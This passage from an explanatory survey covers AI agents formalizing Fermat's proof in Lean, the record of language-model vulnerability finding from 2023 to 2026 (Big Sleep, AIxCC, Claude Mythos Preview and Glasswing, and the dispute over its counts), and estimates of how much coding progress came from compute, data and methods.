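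But the failed attempts also used Lean, so a checkable goal was not enough by itself. The agents also needed a way to keep track of the work, and they could follow a simplified version of Wiles's proof that mathematicians had already published. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same job, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. The new part is how fast a team of agents can turn a known argument into code that passes a strict check.

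The same strengths should carry over to other projects with clear boundaries between the parts. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) finds that agents cooperate efficiently when each can treat the others as tools, with well-defined requests and results. They struggle when they have to work together as long-lived colleagues and no one is clearly in charge. Building Linux is a demanding test of a compiler, although it doesn't cover how fast or readable the compiler is. The billing service is harder to divide and check, because its rules depend on one another and many are specific to the business.

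Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* acknowledges that even the Fermat proof is not yet in a form that Mathlib's maintainers would accept. This matters less for a proof than for most software, because the theorem stays proved even if nobody edits the code again, while a company may have to update its billing service whenever tax rules change.

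## Language models that find vulnerabilities in real software, 2023 to 2026

GPT-4 had done no better than chance on the PrimeVul benchmark, where it saw single functions and could not run them. An agent can read the rest of the project, look up which code calls a function, and run the program to test a suspicion. In 2024 such agents began to find faults that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed. By November 2026 Anthropic alone listed almost 38,000 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software, and security researchers disagreed about how many of them mattered.

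### From suspicion to report

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's procedure. A model first rates every file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting fault. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that processes data from the internet may get a 5. Agents then start on the highest-rated files. Each agent works in a sealed environment with the source code and a working copy of the program. It reads the code until it suspects a fault, such as a length that the code never checks, and runs the program to test the suspicion. If the suspicion is wrong, the agent revises or drops it.

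Many agents working on one project can report the same fault, so Anthropic gives each a different file. Other systems compare the crashes and merge those that happened in the same place. Another agent then rejects findings that are technically valid but trivial, and people check the most serious ones that remain. The project's developers receive a report with an input that reproduces the fault and often a draft patch. To test a patch, the system rebuilds the program, checks that the input that reproduced the fault no longer does so, and runs the project's tests.

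Running the program removes most of the false alarms that made earlier detectors impractical. The detector in the base-rate example flagged 575 of a project's 10,000 functions, and only 80 of the alarms were right. If it had to back each alarm with an input that makes the program misuse memory, the 495 false alarms would disappear, because no such input exists for them. The detector would also miss some real faults. If it found an input for only half of the 80, developers would receive 40 reports, all about real faults.

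The security company Forescout saw a similar effect in OpenNDS, which runs the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks. Forescout's agents, working with static analysers, produced 72 alerts, and a model that reviewed them discarded 66. Another agent tried to trigger the remaining six on a running copy of the software and ruled out four. The last two were real, previously unknown vulnerabilities. This method missed a third vulnerability, which Claude Opus 4.6 had found by itself, because the static analysers could not follow data between two programming languages.

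Memory errors can be confirmed most reliably, because the extra checks that OSS-Fuzz uses can detect them automatically. Anthropic sent 112 reports about the Firefox browser to its developer, Mozilla, and according to Carlini and colleagues every one described a real bug. But Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, count only 22 vulnerabilities among them. A crash proves that a program has a bug, but not that an attacker could exploit it. A claim that 90% or 100% of findings are "real" therefore depends on whether ordinary bugs count.

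### Google's Big Sleep

In October 2024 a Google agent called Big Sleep found a vulnerability in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Google's team of vulnerability researchers, Project Zero, had built the agent with Google DeepMind (Google Project Zero, 2024). The researchers gave it a recent change to SQLite and asked it to look for related problems that the change had not fixed. This was easier than an open-ended search because similar mistakes often occur near one another.

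SQLite normally numbers the columns of a table from zero but uses −1 for a row's built-in identifier. One function did not handle −1 correctly and could write outside the memory reserved for a list. The agent began with a vague idea of what might be wrong. Its first test needed a component that was not installed, so it wrote another, which crashed the program. It described the cause accurately only after that crash. SQLite's developers fixed the fault on the day they received the report, before the faulty code reached an official release.

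Google's researchers then tried to find the same fault with the fuzzer AFL, and failed after 150 hours of processor time. This was a weak test of fuzzing, because AFL works poorly on text formats such as database queries. The projects that regularly fuzzed SQLite had also either left out the faulty component or used an older version of it. The Big Sleep team thought a fuzzer designed for the target would probably be at least as effective.

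Other early results were noisy. According to Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs*, the researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 to find a fault in the Linux kernel in May 2025, at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1 to 50. The model had no tools, so it could not test whether the faults it reported were real. By then, agents with tools were finding faults more steadily. The Hacker News' *Google AI "Big Sleep" Stops Exploitation of Critical SQLite Vulnerability* (2025) covers another SQLite fault, which Google said it had caught before attackers could use it. By late 2025, Big Sleep's public list of faults had more than 70 entries.

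### The AI Cyber Challenge

Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities an ordinary program contains, so discoveries like these do not show what share an agent misses. DARPA avoided this problem in its AI Cyber Challenge, the successor to the Cyber Grand Challenge, by planting faults in real open-source projects. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. Each had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 in language model credit. A system scored for finding a fault only if it submitted an input that triggered it. A patch earned up to three times as many points, and inaccurate submissions reduced the score.

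Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted faults (86%), up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. They patched 43 (68%), up from 25%. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) also reports that they found 18 real vulnerabilities. The detection rate at first appeared to be 77% because DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gave the number of planted faults as 70, which the organisers later corrected.

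The rise from 37% to 86% reflects changes in the competition as well as better models. The two rounds used different projects and faults, and the finalists could run their systems on their own cloud computers instead of in a tightly restricted environment. For comparison, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, also tested an off-the-shelf fuzzer. It found 34 of the 63 faults, though they pointed it at the right parts of each program and counted the best of three runs. It found 30 of the 40 faults in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, whose inputs often have to follow complicated rules. DARPA reports similar success rates for the finalists in both languages, so the language models probably contributed most in Java.

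Much of the ranking depended on ordinary engineering. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to the runner-up's 219.4, largely because the systems of its two closest rivals stopped working partway through. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system reliably applying basic techniques would have finished in the top three. The third-placed team, Theori, would have come second without its 16.3-point penalty for inaccurate submissions.

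### OpenSSL and Firefox

In January 2026 the developers of OpenSSL, the encryption library that had contained Heartbleed, announced twelve new vulnerabilities, all of which the security company AISLE had found with an AI system. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes AISLE as saying that it found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL vulnerabilities given 2025 numbers in CVE, the public register of vulnerabilities. Three of the twelve dated from 1998 to 2000 and had gone undetected through millions of hours of fuzzing. In five cases the developers adopted a patch the system had proposed.

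OpenSSL's developers accepted these findings, which makes them better evidence than a company's count of its own discoveries. The developers rated one as high severity, one as moderate and ten as low. AISLE found all twelve of the announced vulnerabilities, but that doesn't show what share of its reports were correct.

Nine days later Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that a member of Anthropic's staff or an outside researcher had validated each one. According to The Hacker News (2026), the work focused on serious memory errors, which are the easiest to confirm. The count includes only validated findings, so it does not measure how often the model was wrong.

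There are fewer Firefox results, but they are easier to interpret because Mozilla judged them. The same model had scanned nearly 6,000 files over two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of the 22 vulnerabilities as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, but gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, through Project Glasswing, because it feared that attackers would misuse a general release. Carlini and colleagues had run the model once on each of about 7,000 entry points to open-source programs. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two mildest of five severity categories, compared with roughly 250 to 275 for Opus 4.6.

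One of the faults it found had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. The thousand runs that uncovered it cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Another fault, in the video software FFmpeg, had been a vulnerability for 16 years. It appears only when a counter reaches one particular value, so a fuzzer could run the same lines many times without triggering it.

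At first outsiders could check very little of this, because developers had patched fewer than 1% of the findings and Anthropic kept the rest secret. Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of the documents containing the secret findings, so anyone can check a document against its hash once Anthropic releases it. A match proves that Anthropic had the document by the time it published the hash, but not that the finding is correct.

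Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, published on 22 May 2026, gave the first detailed figures. The model had reported 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 90.6% to be real and 62.4% to be both real and of high or critical severity. Anthropic therefore estimated that the model had found nearly 3,900 real vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, which assumes that the reviewed findings were typical of the 6,202. These rates do not apply to the other 16,817 candidates, which the model had rated as less severe.

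Anthropic also reported that it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Outsiders cannot verify most of those in the partners' own software. Mozilla's are an exception, since it fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and considered the model's false-positive rate better than human testers'.

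### Unit 42's scan of 3,915 projects

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports even more confirmed findings in *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst*. It scanned 3,915 open-source projects in two months with agents that used several companies' models, and counted 14,090 confirmed vulnerabilities. It rated 29% of them as high or critical under one version of the scoring system and 40% under another.

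Unit 42's own software confirmed the findings by replaying each one in a clean environment. Only 8% were memory errors or other faults that fuzzers usually find. Many of the rest were logic flaws, such as missing permission checks. A replay cannot show whether the developers meant to allow the behaviour, so it is weaker evidence for these flaws than for memory errors. The best outside confirmation is that 85 of the findings matched vulnerabilities in public records, most of which appeared two to eight weeks after Unit 42 found them.

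Unit 42 also compared models on 14 projects. The most productive model found 235 vulnerabilities, including 185 that no other model found, and the least productive found 139, including 93 that no other model found. If the models had found nearly everything, their lists would have overlapped far more, so many faults probably remain. But false findings would also tend to differ between models, and some may have passed the replay.

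### Controlled tests

Benchmarks with known answers had become too easy by then. Ben Asher and colleagues report that in late 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving all of CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities. They turned to unreported vulnerabilities partly to rule out contamination, in which a model has already seen the answers in its training data.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, tests a wider set of skills. According to its evaluation of Mythos Preview, which OODA Loop reproduces, the best models two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level security tasks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks on computer networks. The institute had told the model to attack and given it network access. These simulations test whether a model can carry out a long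 attack, but they don't measure how many of its bug reports a developer would accept.

In 2025 Forescout found that 55% of 50 models failed at basic vulnerability research. In 2026 all eight models it tested found the faults in two short programs. Forescout then gave each model five attempts to find critical vulnerabilities in an older version of OpenNDS. Only 5 of the 40 attempts found one, while 28 reported a vulnerability that did not exist or that an attacker could not use. Three of the five successes came from Claude Opus 4.6. Success on short exercises was therefore a poor guide to how well a model would do on a real project, at least without a separate step to confirm its findings.

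### The burden on maintainers

Many people send bug reports written by AI without checking them. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, estimated in 2025 that about a fifth of the reports to its bug bounty were worthless AI output, and that about 5% of that year's reports described a genuine vulnerability. In January 2026 he announced the end of the bounty, which had paid more than $90,000 for 81 vulnerabilities since 2019. In the same month curl released fixes for six vulnerabilities, three of which AISLE had found with its AI system.

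Even good reports take time to deal with. Developers needed two weeks on average to patch a serious fault that Mythos Preview had found, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. By 22 May they had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic said that most of the usual 90 days for a fix remained and that it had probably not counted every patch, but acknowledged that it was adding to the load on an overloaded system. Many open-source projects lack reliable funding for maintenance, according to *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026).

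Writing a patch is no longer the slowest part of fixing a vulnerability. Systems in the AI Cyber Challenge submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes. According to Anthropic, companies that used Claude Opus 4.7 on their own code patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, because they did not have to go through volunteer maintainers. In an open-source project, someone has to confirm that the fault matters and that the patch breaks nothing else.

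Anthropic's own checking also fell behind. In October 2026 it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the company launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that had asked for everything. This gets findings to developers sooner but leaves them to weed out the false ones.

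People who find a vulnerability and the developers who fix it usually keep it secret until a patch is ready. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that this secrecy now offers less protection, because AI agents can work out how to attack a program from small public clues. If so, maintainers would have to release patches faster while they also have more reports to read.

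### The dispute over the counts

Critics doubted Anthropic's numbers early on. In June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that it was "a big problem" that the company was asking for trust while withholding the details. The most detailed criticism comes from Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that Anthropic's public ledger marked 217 of 37,966 findings as fixed, only 15 more than in September.

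Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared this with Anthropic's dashboard and found that the number of fixes depends on the definition. The 217 are findings with the status "fixed" in the ledger, but Anthropic counts 629 for which developers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. Combined with the May figures that Openwall (2026) quotes from the same dashboard, this gives a different picture of the trend:

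| Anthropic's open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 (all severities) | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The number patched rose from 6% to 12% of the number reported. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the dashboard showed 421 patches in early September, so developers released roughly 200 more over the next two months, not 15. But Anthropic added almost 12,000 candidates in the same period, so Garrity is right that discovery is moving faster than repair.

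Garrity also questions Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are real, because the ledger lists 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. Cornelißen points out that the rate covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms have reviewed, about 17% of the total, and that Anthropic counts duplicates as valid. Counting duplicates is reasonable for measuring the model's accuracy, since a duplicate is a real fault that someone else also found, but it overstates the benefit, because reporting a known fault makes nobody safer. Developers had patched 18 of the faults in the September ledger before Anthropic reported them.

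The results at curl were much worse than 94.2%. By November Stenberg had assessed 25 of the 34 published reports from Anthropic, and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and 6 were of low severity. VulnCheck links these reports to the new scanner, which leaves the checking to maintainers, so the reports may not have gone through outside review. Review might not have solved the problem, since in May Stenberg examined five curl findings labelled "confirmed" and found three false alarms, one ordinary bug and one low-severity vulnerability. curl is a single, heavily tested project, so its results may not be typical.

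Anthropic's early figures have held up worst on severity. In April, its contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports. Among the findings in the ledger by September that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers know more about how people use their software, including whether an attacker could reach the faulty code.

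VulnCheck's other comparison is less persuasive. The company traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the 93,450 published in 2026 by early November. But this count can miss faults that Anthropic found, because some projects fix faults without creating an entry, and Glasswing's partners can repair their own products without crediting Anthropic. VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442. That could mean most of the faults were of little use to attackers, or that developers patched them in time.

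## How much came from compute, from data and from better methods

By 2026 the models that found vulnerabilities were mostly the same general models that wrote code, so both abilities improved together. Developers had used more compute, more and better data, and better methods, from network design to the tools an agent uses. Researchers can measure each contribution fairly well in small models that they train themselves, but for the leading models they depend on the few figures companies publish.

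### Loss and working programs

A model's loss is its prediction error on text it has not seen. It is the same cross-entropy that Hindle and colleagues used to compare Java with English. Chen and colleagues trained versions of Codex with different numbers of parameters, *N*, and found that the loss closely followed

loss = (*N* / 59,200,000)⁻⁰·¹³.

A model with ten times the parameters has about 26% less loss (10⁻⁰·¹³ ≈ 0.74). A fitted formula like this is called a scaling law. Developers use scaling laws to estimate a large model's loss from the results of small ones before paying to train the large one.

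A lower loss does not determine how many more problems a model will solve. Suppose a program contains 20 tokens that the model must get right, and its average loss on them is ℓ, measured with natural logarithms. The chance that it gets all of them right is *e* to the power −20ℓ:

| Average loss on the 20 tokens | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.03% |
| 0.2 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 14% |
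| 0.05 | 37% |
| 0.025 | 61% |

The loss halves with each row, but success rises by 2 percentage points at first and by more than 20 later. For a program with 200 such tokens, a loss of 0.05 would still give only about one success in 22,000 attempts. The same improvement in loss can therefore raise scores a lot on one benchmark and hardly at all on another. The published loss is also an average over every token, including brackets and repeated names, so it can fall without the model getting better at the tokens that matter.

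Real tasks have many correct solutions, so the table shows only the shape of the relationship. Chen and colleagues found a similar S-shaped curve when they plotted pass rates against the logarithm of model size. Their scaling law gives a 38% drop in loss between the models with 300 million and 12 billion parameters. Over the same range, the share of HumanEval problems solved in one attempt rose from 13.2% to 28.8%, which they could learn only by running the tests.

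### Training compute since Codex

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Codex had 12 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, which gives

6 × (12 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ operations.

This covers only the training on code. OpenAI had already trained the underlying GPT-3 model on about 300 billion tokens, which took roughly another 2 × 10²² operations.

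Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-author of the Codex paper, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. That limit is about 14,000 times the compute used to train Codex on code, or 3,500 times the total when GPT-3's training is included. According to a forum discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning, and many of the models used considerably less. One commenter there points out that the largest Claude models may have exceeded the limit, since Kaplan wrote only "most".

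Codex was small even for its time, so these ratios exaggerate the growth. Training the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, took about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would have used about 320 times as many, so the number would have grown by an average factor of 2.6 a year.

Companies' total spending on compute has grown faster than that. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The money also pays for experiments and for answering customers' requests, so it is a poor measure of the size of any one training run.

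### From GitHub scrapes to selected data

Codex gave early evidence that the choice of training data matters a lot. GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters but saw little code in training, did only about as well on HumanEval as the Codex version with 300 million. GPT-Neo, a smaller model trained on the same mixture as GPT-J, matched a Codex version about one-thirtieth its size. The comparison favours Codex, because the other two models also had to learn about many other subjects from the web, but for short Python functions, choosing the right data helped as much as a large increase in model size.

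The Codex team collected the Python files it could find on GitHub and removed those that looked unsuitable. Later teams selected files much more carefully. GitHub contains many copied files, which use up compute without improving the model much and make it more likely that benchmark answers end up in the training data. Developers remove exact copies and near-copies, then filter out files that seem machine-generated or badly written.

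Licences also affected which code some developers used for training. After Copilot's launch, programmers objected that it could reproduce their code without the credit their licences required, and in November 2022 some of them sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI. BigCode, an open research project, built its collection, The Stack, from code under permissive licences, which allow reuse with few conditions, and let programmers withdraw their work. The Stack v2, from 2024, drew on Software Heritage, a public archive of source code. It also included files with no licence, but excluded code whose licence requires derived software to carry the same terms. After filtering, about 900 billion tokens remained for training StarCoder2, the open model that did badly on PrimeVul.

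Microsoft researchers went much further in selecting data for phi-1, a model with 1.3 billion parameters described in *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar and colleagues, 2023). They trained it on about 6 billion tokens of code that a classifier had picked for its educational value, and 1 billion tokens of textbook-style material written by GPT-3.5. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of generated exercises. Phi-1 solved 50.6% of HumanEval problems with one attempt at each, well above Codex's score. Training it took roughly a twentieth of the compute that OpenAI had spent on training Codex on code.

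That result probably overstates what good data can do. The exercises had the same form as HumanEval's problems, and the model solved only about 29% of HumanEval before training on the exercises. Gunasekar and colleagues removed the exercises that most resembled HumanEval problems and still got good results, so the model had not simply memorised answers. But it may have learned only one narrow kind of task. The compute comparison also leaves out the training of GPT-3.5, which wrote the textbooks.

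The same problem affects other synthetic data, which is training material generated by a model. For example, NVIDIA's contest system was trained on reasoning generated by GLM-5.2. Some of the improvement that seems to come from better data therefore comes from compute that someone else has already used.

### How much code a model needs

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on a little data or a small model on a lot. To find the best balance for code, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on 2 to 128 billion tokens. One of the formulas they fitted was

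loss = 0.2193 + 534.374 / *N*⁰·⁴⁸⁵³ + 76.0743 / *D*⁰·²⁹⁸³,

where *D* is the number of training tokens. The first term is a floor that no amount of scaling removes. The second is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from having too little data.

For a model with Codex's 12 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the second term is about 0.007 and the third about 0.040. Doubling the parameters would lower the loss by 0.002, and doubling the data would lower it by 0.007. Both would cost the same compute, so more data would be much the better purchase. (Codex itself started from GPT-3 and used different data, so this applies only to a similar model trained from scratch on Luo and colleagues' collection.)

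They tested the balance by training three larger models with the same compute, about 5.4 × 10²¹ operations:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 20 | 0.2568 |
| 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 150 | 0.2538 |
| 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 424 | 0.2585 |

The usual recommendation for ordinary language is 20 training tokens per parameter, and Codex used about eight. The best of the three models used 150 and was about a third of the size of the first, so it would be cheaper to run. But its loss was only 1.2% lower, which may not be noticeable on programming tasks.

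Luo and colleagues attribute the large amount of data that code models need to the repetitiveness of code, which Hindle and colleagues measured. A model soon learns the common patterns, and then needs much more code to encounter anything new. Luo and colleagues suggest that harder, better-chosen code would help more than simply adding more of it.

The supply of code is limited. The filtered GitHub collection that Luo and colleagues started from held about 1.2 trillion tokens. At 150 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 8 billion parameters, and the best ratio rises with compute. This may explain why most prominent specialised code models had 32 billion parameters or fewer, although developers also keep such models small so that autocomplete responds quickly.

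The experiments do not settle whether code models will eventually stop improving. The formula above implies that loss cannot fall below about 0.22. A more flexible formula has no such floor and fitted slightly better, with an average error of 0.82% instead of 1.03%. It also predicted the losses of the three larger models more accurately.

### Stretching the supply

Developers can get more from a limited collection of data by training on it more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that up to about four passes over the same text work almost as well as new text, and that further passes help less and less. StarCoder2's largest version trained on more than 4 trillion tokens, making between four and five passes over its data.

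Another option is to add code in other programming languages. In a separate paper also called *Scaling Laws for Code*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models on 64 billion tokens of one language, then either repeated the same tokens or added 64 billion tokens of a second language. For six of the seven languages they tested, adding a second language generally gave a lower loss on the first language than repeating the first did. Java gained most, especially from C#, which has a similar structure. The size of that gain is uncertain because the paper's text and table give different losses for the Java models.

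Python was the exception, since adding any language but Java made the model slightly worse at Python than a second pass over the Python data. In separate experiments on single languages, Python also gained the most from extra data and larger models, while Rust gained much less. Yang and colleagues suggest that Rust's strict rules make it easier for models to learn, while Python allows more ways to write the same thing. A scaling law fitted to one language may therefore predict another poorly.

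Ordinary text can also help make up for a shortage of code. Luo and colleagues repeated their experiments with mixtures that were 30% or 70% natural language, which took another 234 training runs. The added text lowered the loss on code when code was scarce, but raised it when the models had plenty of code and compute. This loss measures only how well a model predicts code. A coding assistant also needs to understand bug reports written in English, so the best mixture for predicting code may not be the best one for an assistant.

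### Sixfold a year

Better methods let developers build equally capable models with less compute. To measure how much less, researchers have to compare models from different years, but no single benchmark works for all of them. HumanEval is too easy for the best models of 2026, which solve nearly all of it, and GPT-3 would have failed nearly all of SWE-bench.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark is

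score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is now the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Enough models had taken several of the same benchmarks for a computer to fit all these numbers at once, using 1,324 scores.

They then related capability to training compute, *F*:

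*C* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*.

Here *k* measures what a developer gains from more compute with the same methods, and *b* measures how good the methods are. To find *k*, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, since each generation used one training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

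exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

The estimate is very sensitive to *k*. The first Llama generation alone gives a factor of 5, the second gives 4, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. Allowing for statistical error, Ho and colleagues put the range at 1 (no improvement in methods) to 50.

Their figures also allow a rough split of recent progress. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, and would have risen by about 0.3 with compute held constant, which suggests that better methods produced a little over half of the gain. But the second figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units, so the share could be anything from a fifth to nine tenths.

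The choice of estimate matters even more over longer periods. Over six years, a sixfold annual gain multiplies to about 47,000 and a twofold annual gain to 64. The 320-fold growth in training compute from GPT-3 to a model at Kaplan's limit falls between the two. Kaplan favours the higher estimates and writes that better algorithms have dominated recent progress. This is useful evidence because Anthropic can see its own training data, but it covers only one company. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that published estimates of efficiency gains differ by a factor of about ten.

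The sixfold figure also includes any gains from better data. The models within each Llama generation shared the same data as well as the same algorithms, so improvements in either between generations count towards *b*. The scale also measures general capability rather than programming. Its predicted score on SWE-bench Verified was too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which suggests that some developers had concentrated on code more than others, so their gains in coding could have a different mix of causes.

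### Gains after pretraining

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its models after pretraining, before any reinforcement learning (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). These figures help to separate the effect of pretraining from that of later training. The test text came from the company's own source code, so the loss directly measures how well the models predict code.

Pretraining loss barely moved from 2022 until early 2026. Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculates that it fell by about 0.022 a year. The starting level was roughly 0.99, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Yet over the same period, models went from failing almost every SWE-bench task to resolving most of them. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) concludes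 that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models.

Kaplan made a similar comparison using an index of general capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

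The first three models were almost equally good at predicting code, but their Codeforces ratings rose from 808 to 2724. Reinforcement learning and long reasoning probably explain the rise, since they were the main changes. GPT-4.5 had by far the best pretraining of the four but still scored below o1 and o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

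OpenAI's series has weaknesses. It uses little test text, and the company changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer on average, each is harder to predict, and an unadjusted loss would understate the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. The change in tokens cannot explain the differences between the models in the table.

Pretraining has since become more important again. Cotra and Denain find that from about February 2026 the loss fell by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast as before. The contributions of different inputs change from year to year, so an average over the whole period can be misleading.

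The split is less extreme for open models. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compared open reasoning models with the same pretraining loss. The newer ones were still better, improving at 52% of the rate of the best open models overall, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. The result was similar when Ivanov measured the loss on code. About half of the progress therefore came from something other than better prediction.

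### Compute for reinforcement learning and for answers

Improving a model after pretraining also takes compute, although reinforcement learning at first used only a small share of the total. DeepSeek reported using about 147,000 hours of processor time to turn its base model into R1, about 5% of the 2.8 million hours it used to train the base model. By mid-2025 some developers were using far more compute for reinforcement learning, and xAI probably used nearly as much for Grok 4's reinforcement learning as for its pretraining.

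Spending on reinforcement learning cannot keep growing this fast. If it starts at 5% of the cost of pretraining, a developer can increase it twentyfold while only about doubling the total cost. Reinforcement learning then costs as much as pretraining, so another twentyfold increase would multiply the total by more than ten. Part of the rapid progress of 2024 and 2025 may therefore have been a one-time gain as spending on reinforcement learning caught up with spending on pretraining.

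The timing fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index grew 90% faster after April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that this acceleration was mainly at OpenAI, and that progress at Anthropic sped up by a similar factor, about two, only in late 2025. The same cause could explain both accelerations if each began when the company started large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning.

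Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so an answer of 86,000 tokens, the average for GLM-5.2 on olympiad problems, takes about 430 times as much compute as a 200-token function from a model of the same size. Sampling many programs, as AlphaCode did, adds to this. Training compute figures include none of this extra compute, so a model that writes very long answers can look as if it had learned more efficiently.

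The improvement is hard to credit to compute for reinforcement learning or compute for answers alone. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to use a long answer, and much of that training would be wasted if the model could not give one. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, visible reasoning and more compute for answers all arrived within the same few months. It found no acceleration on an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This may be because developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of task.

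*Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, by Redwood Research, disputes some critics' suspicion that recent gains depended on spending ever more on each answer, which would soon become too expensive. One check is to compare the growth in cost per answer with the growth in the length of tasks that models can complete. If cost grows no faster than task length, a company pays no more than before for each hour of human work the model does.

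### Why the shares are hard to separate

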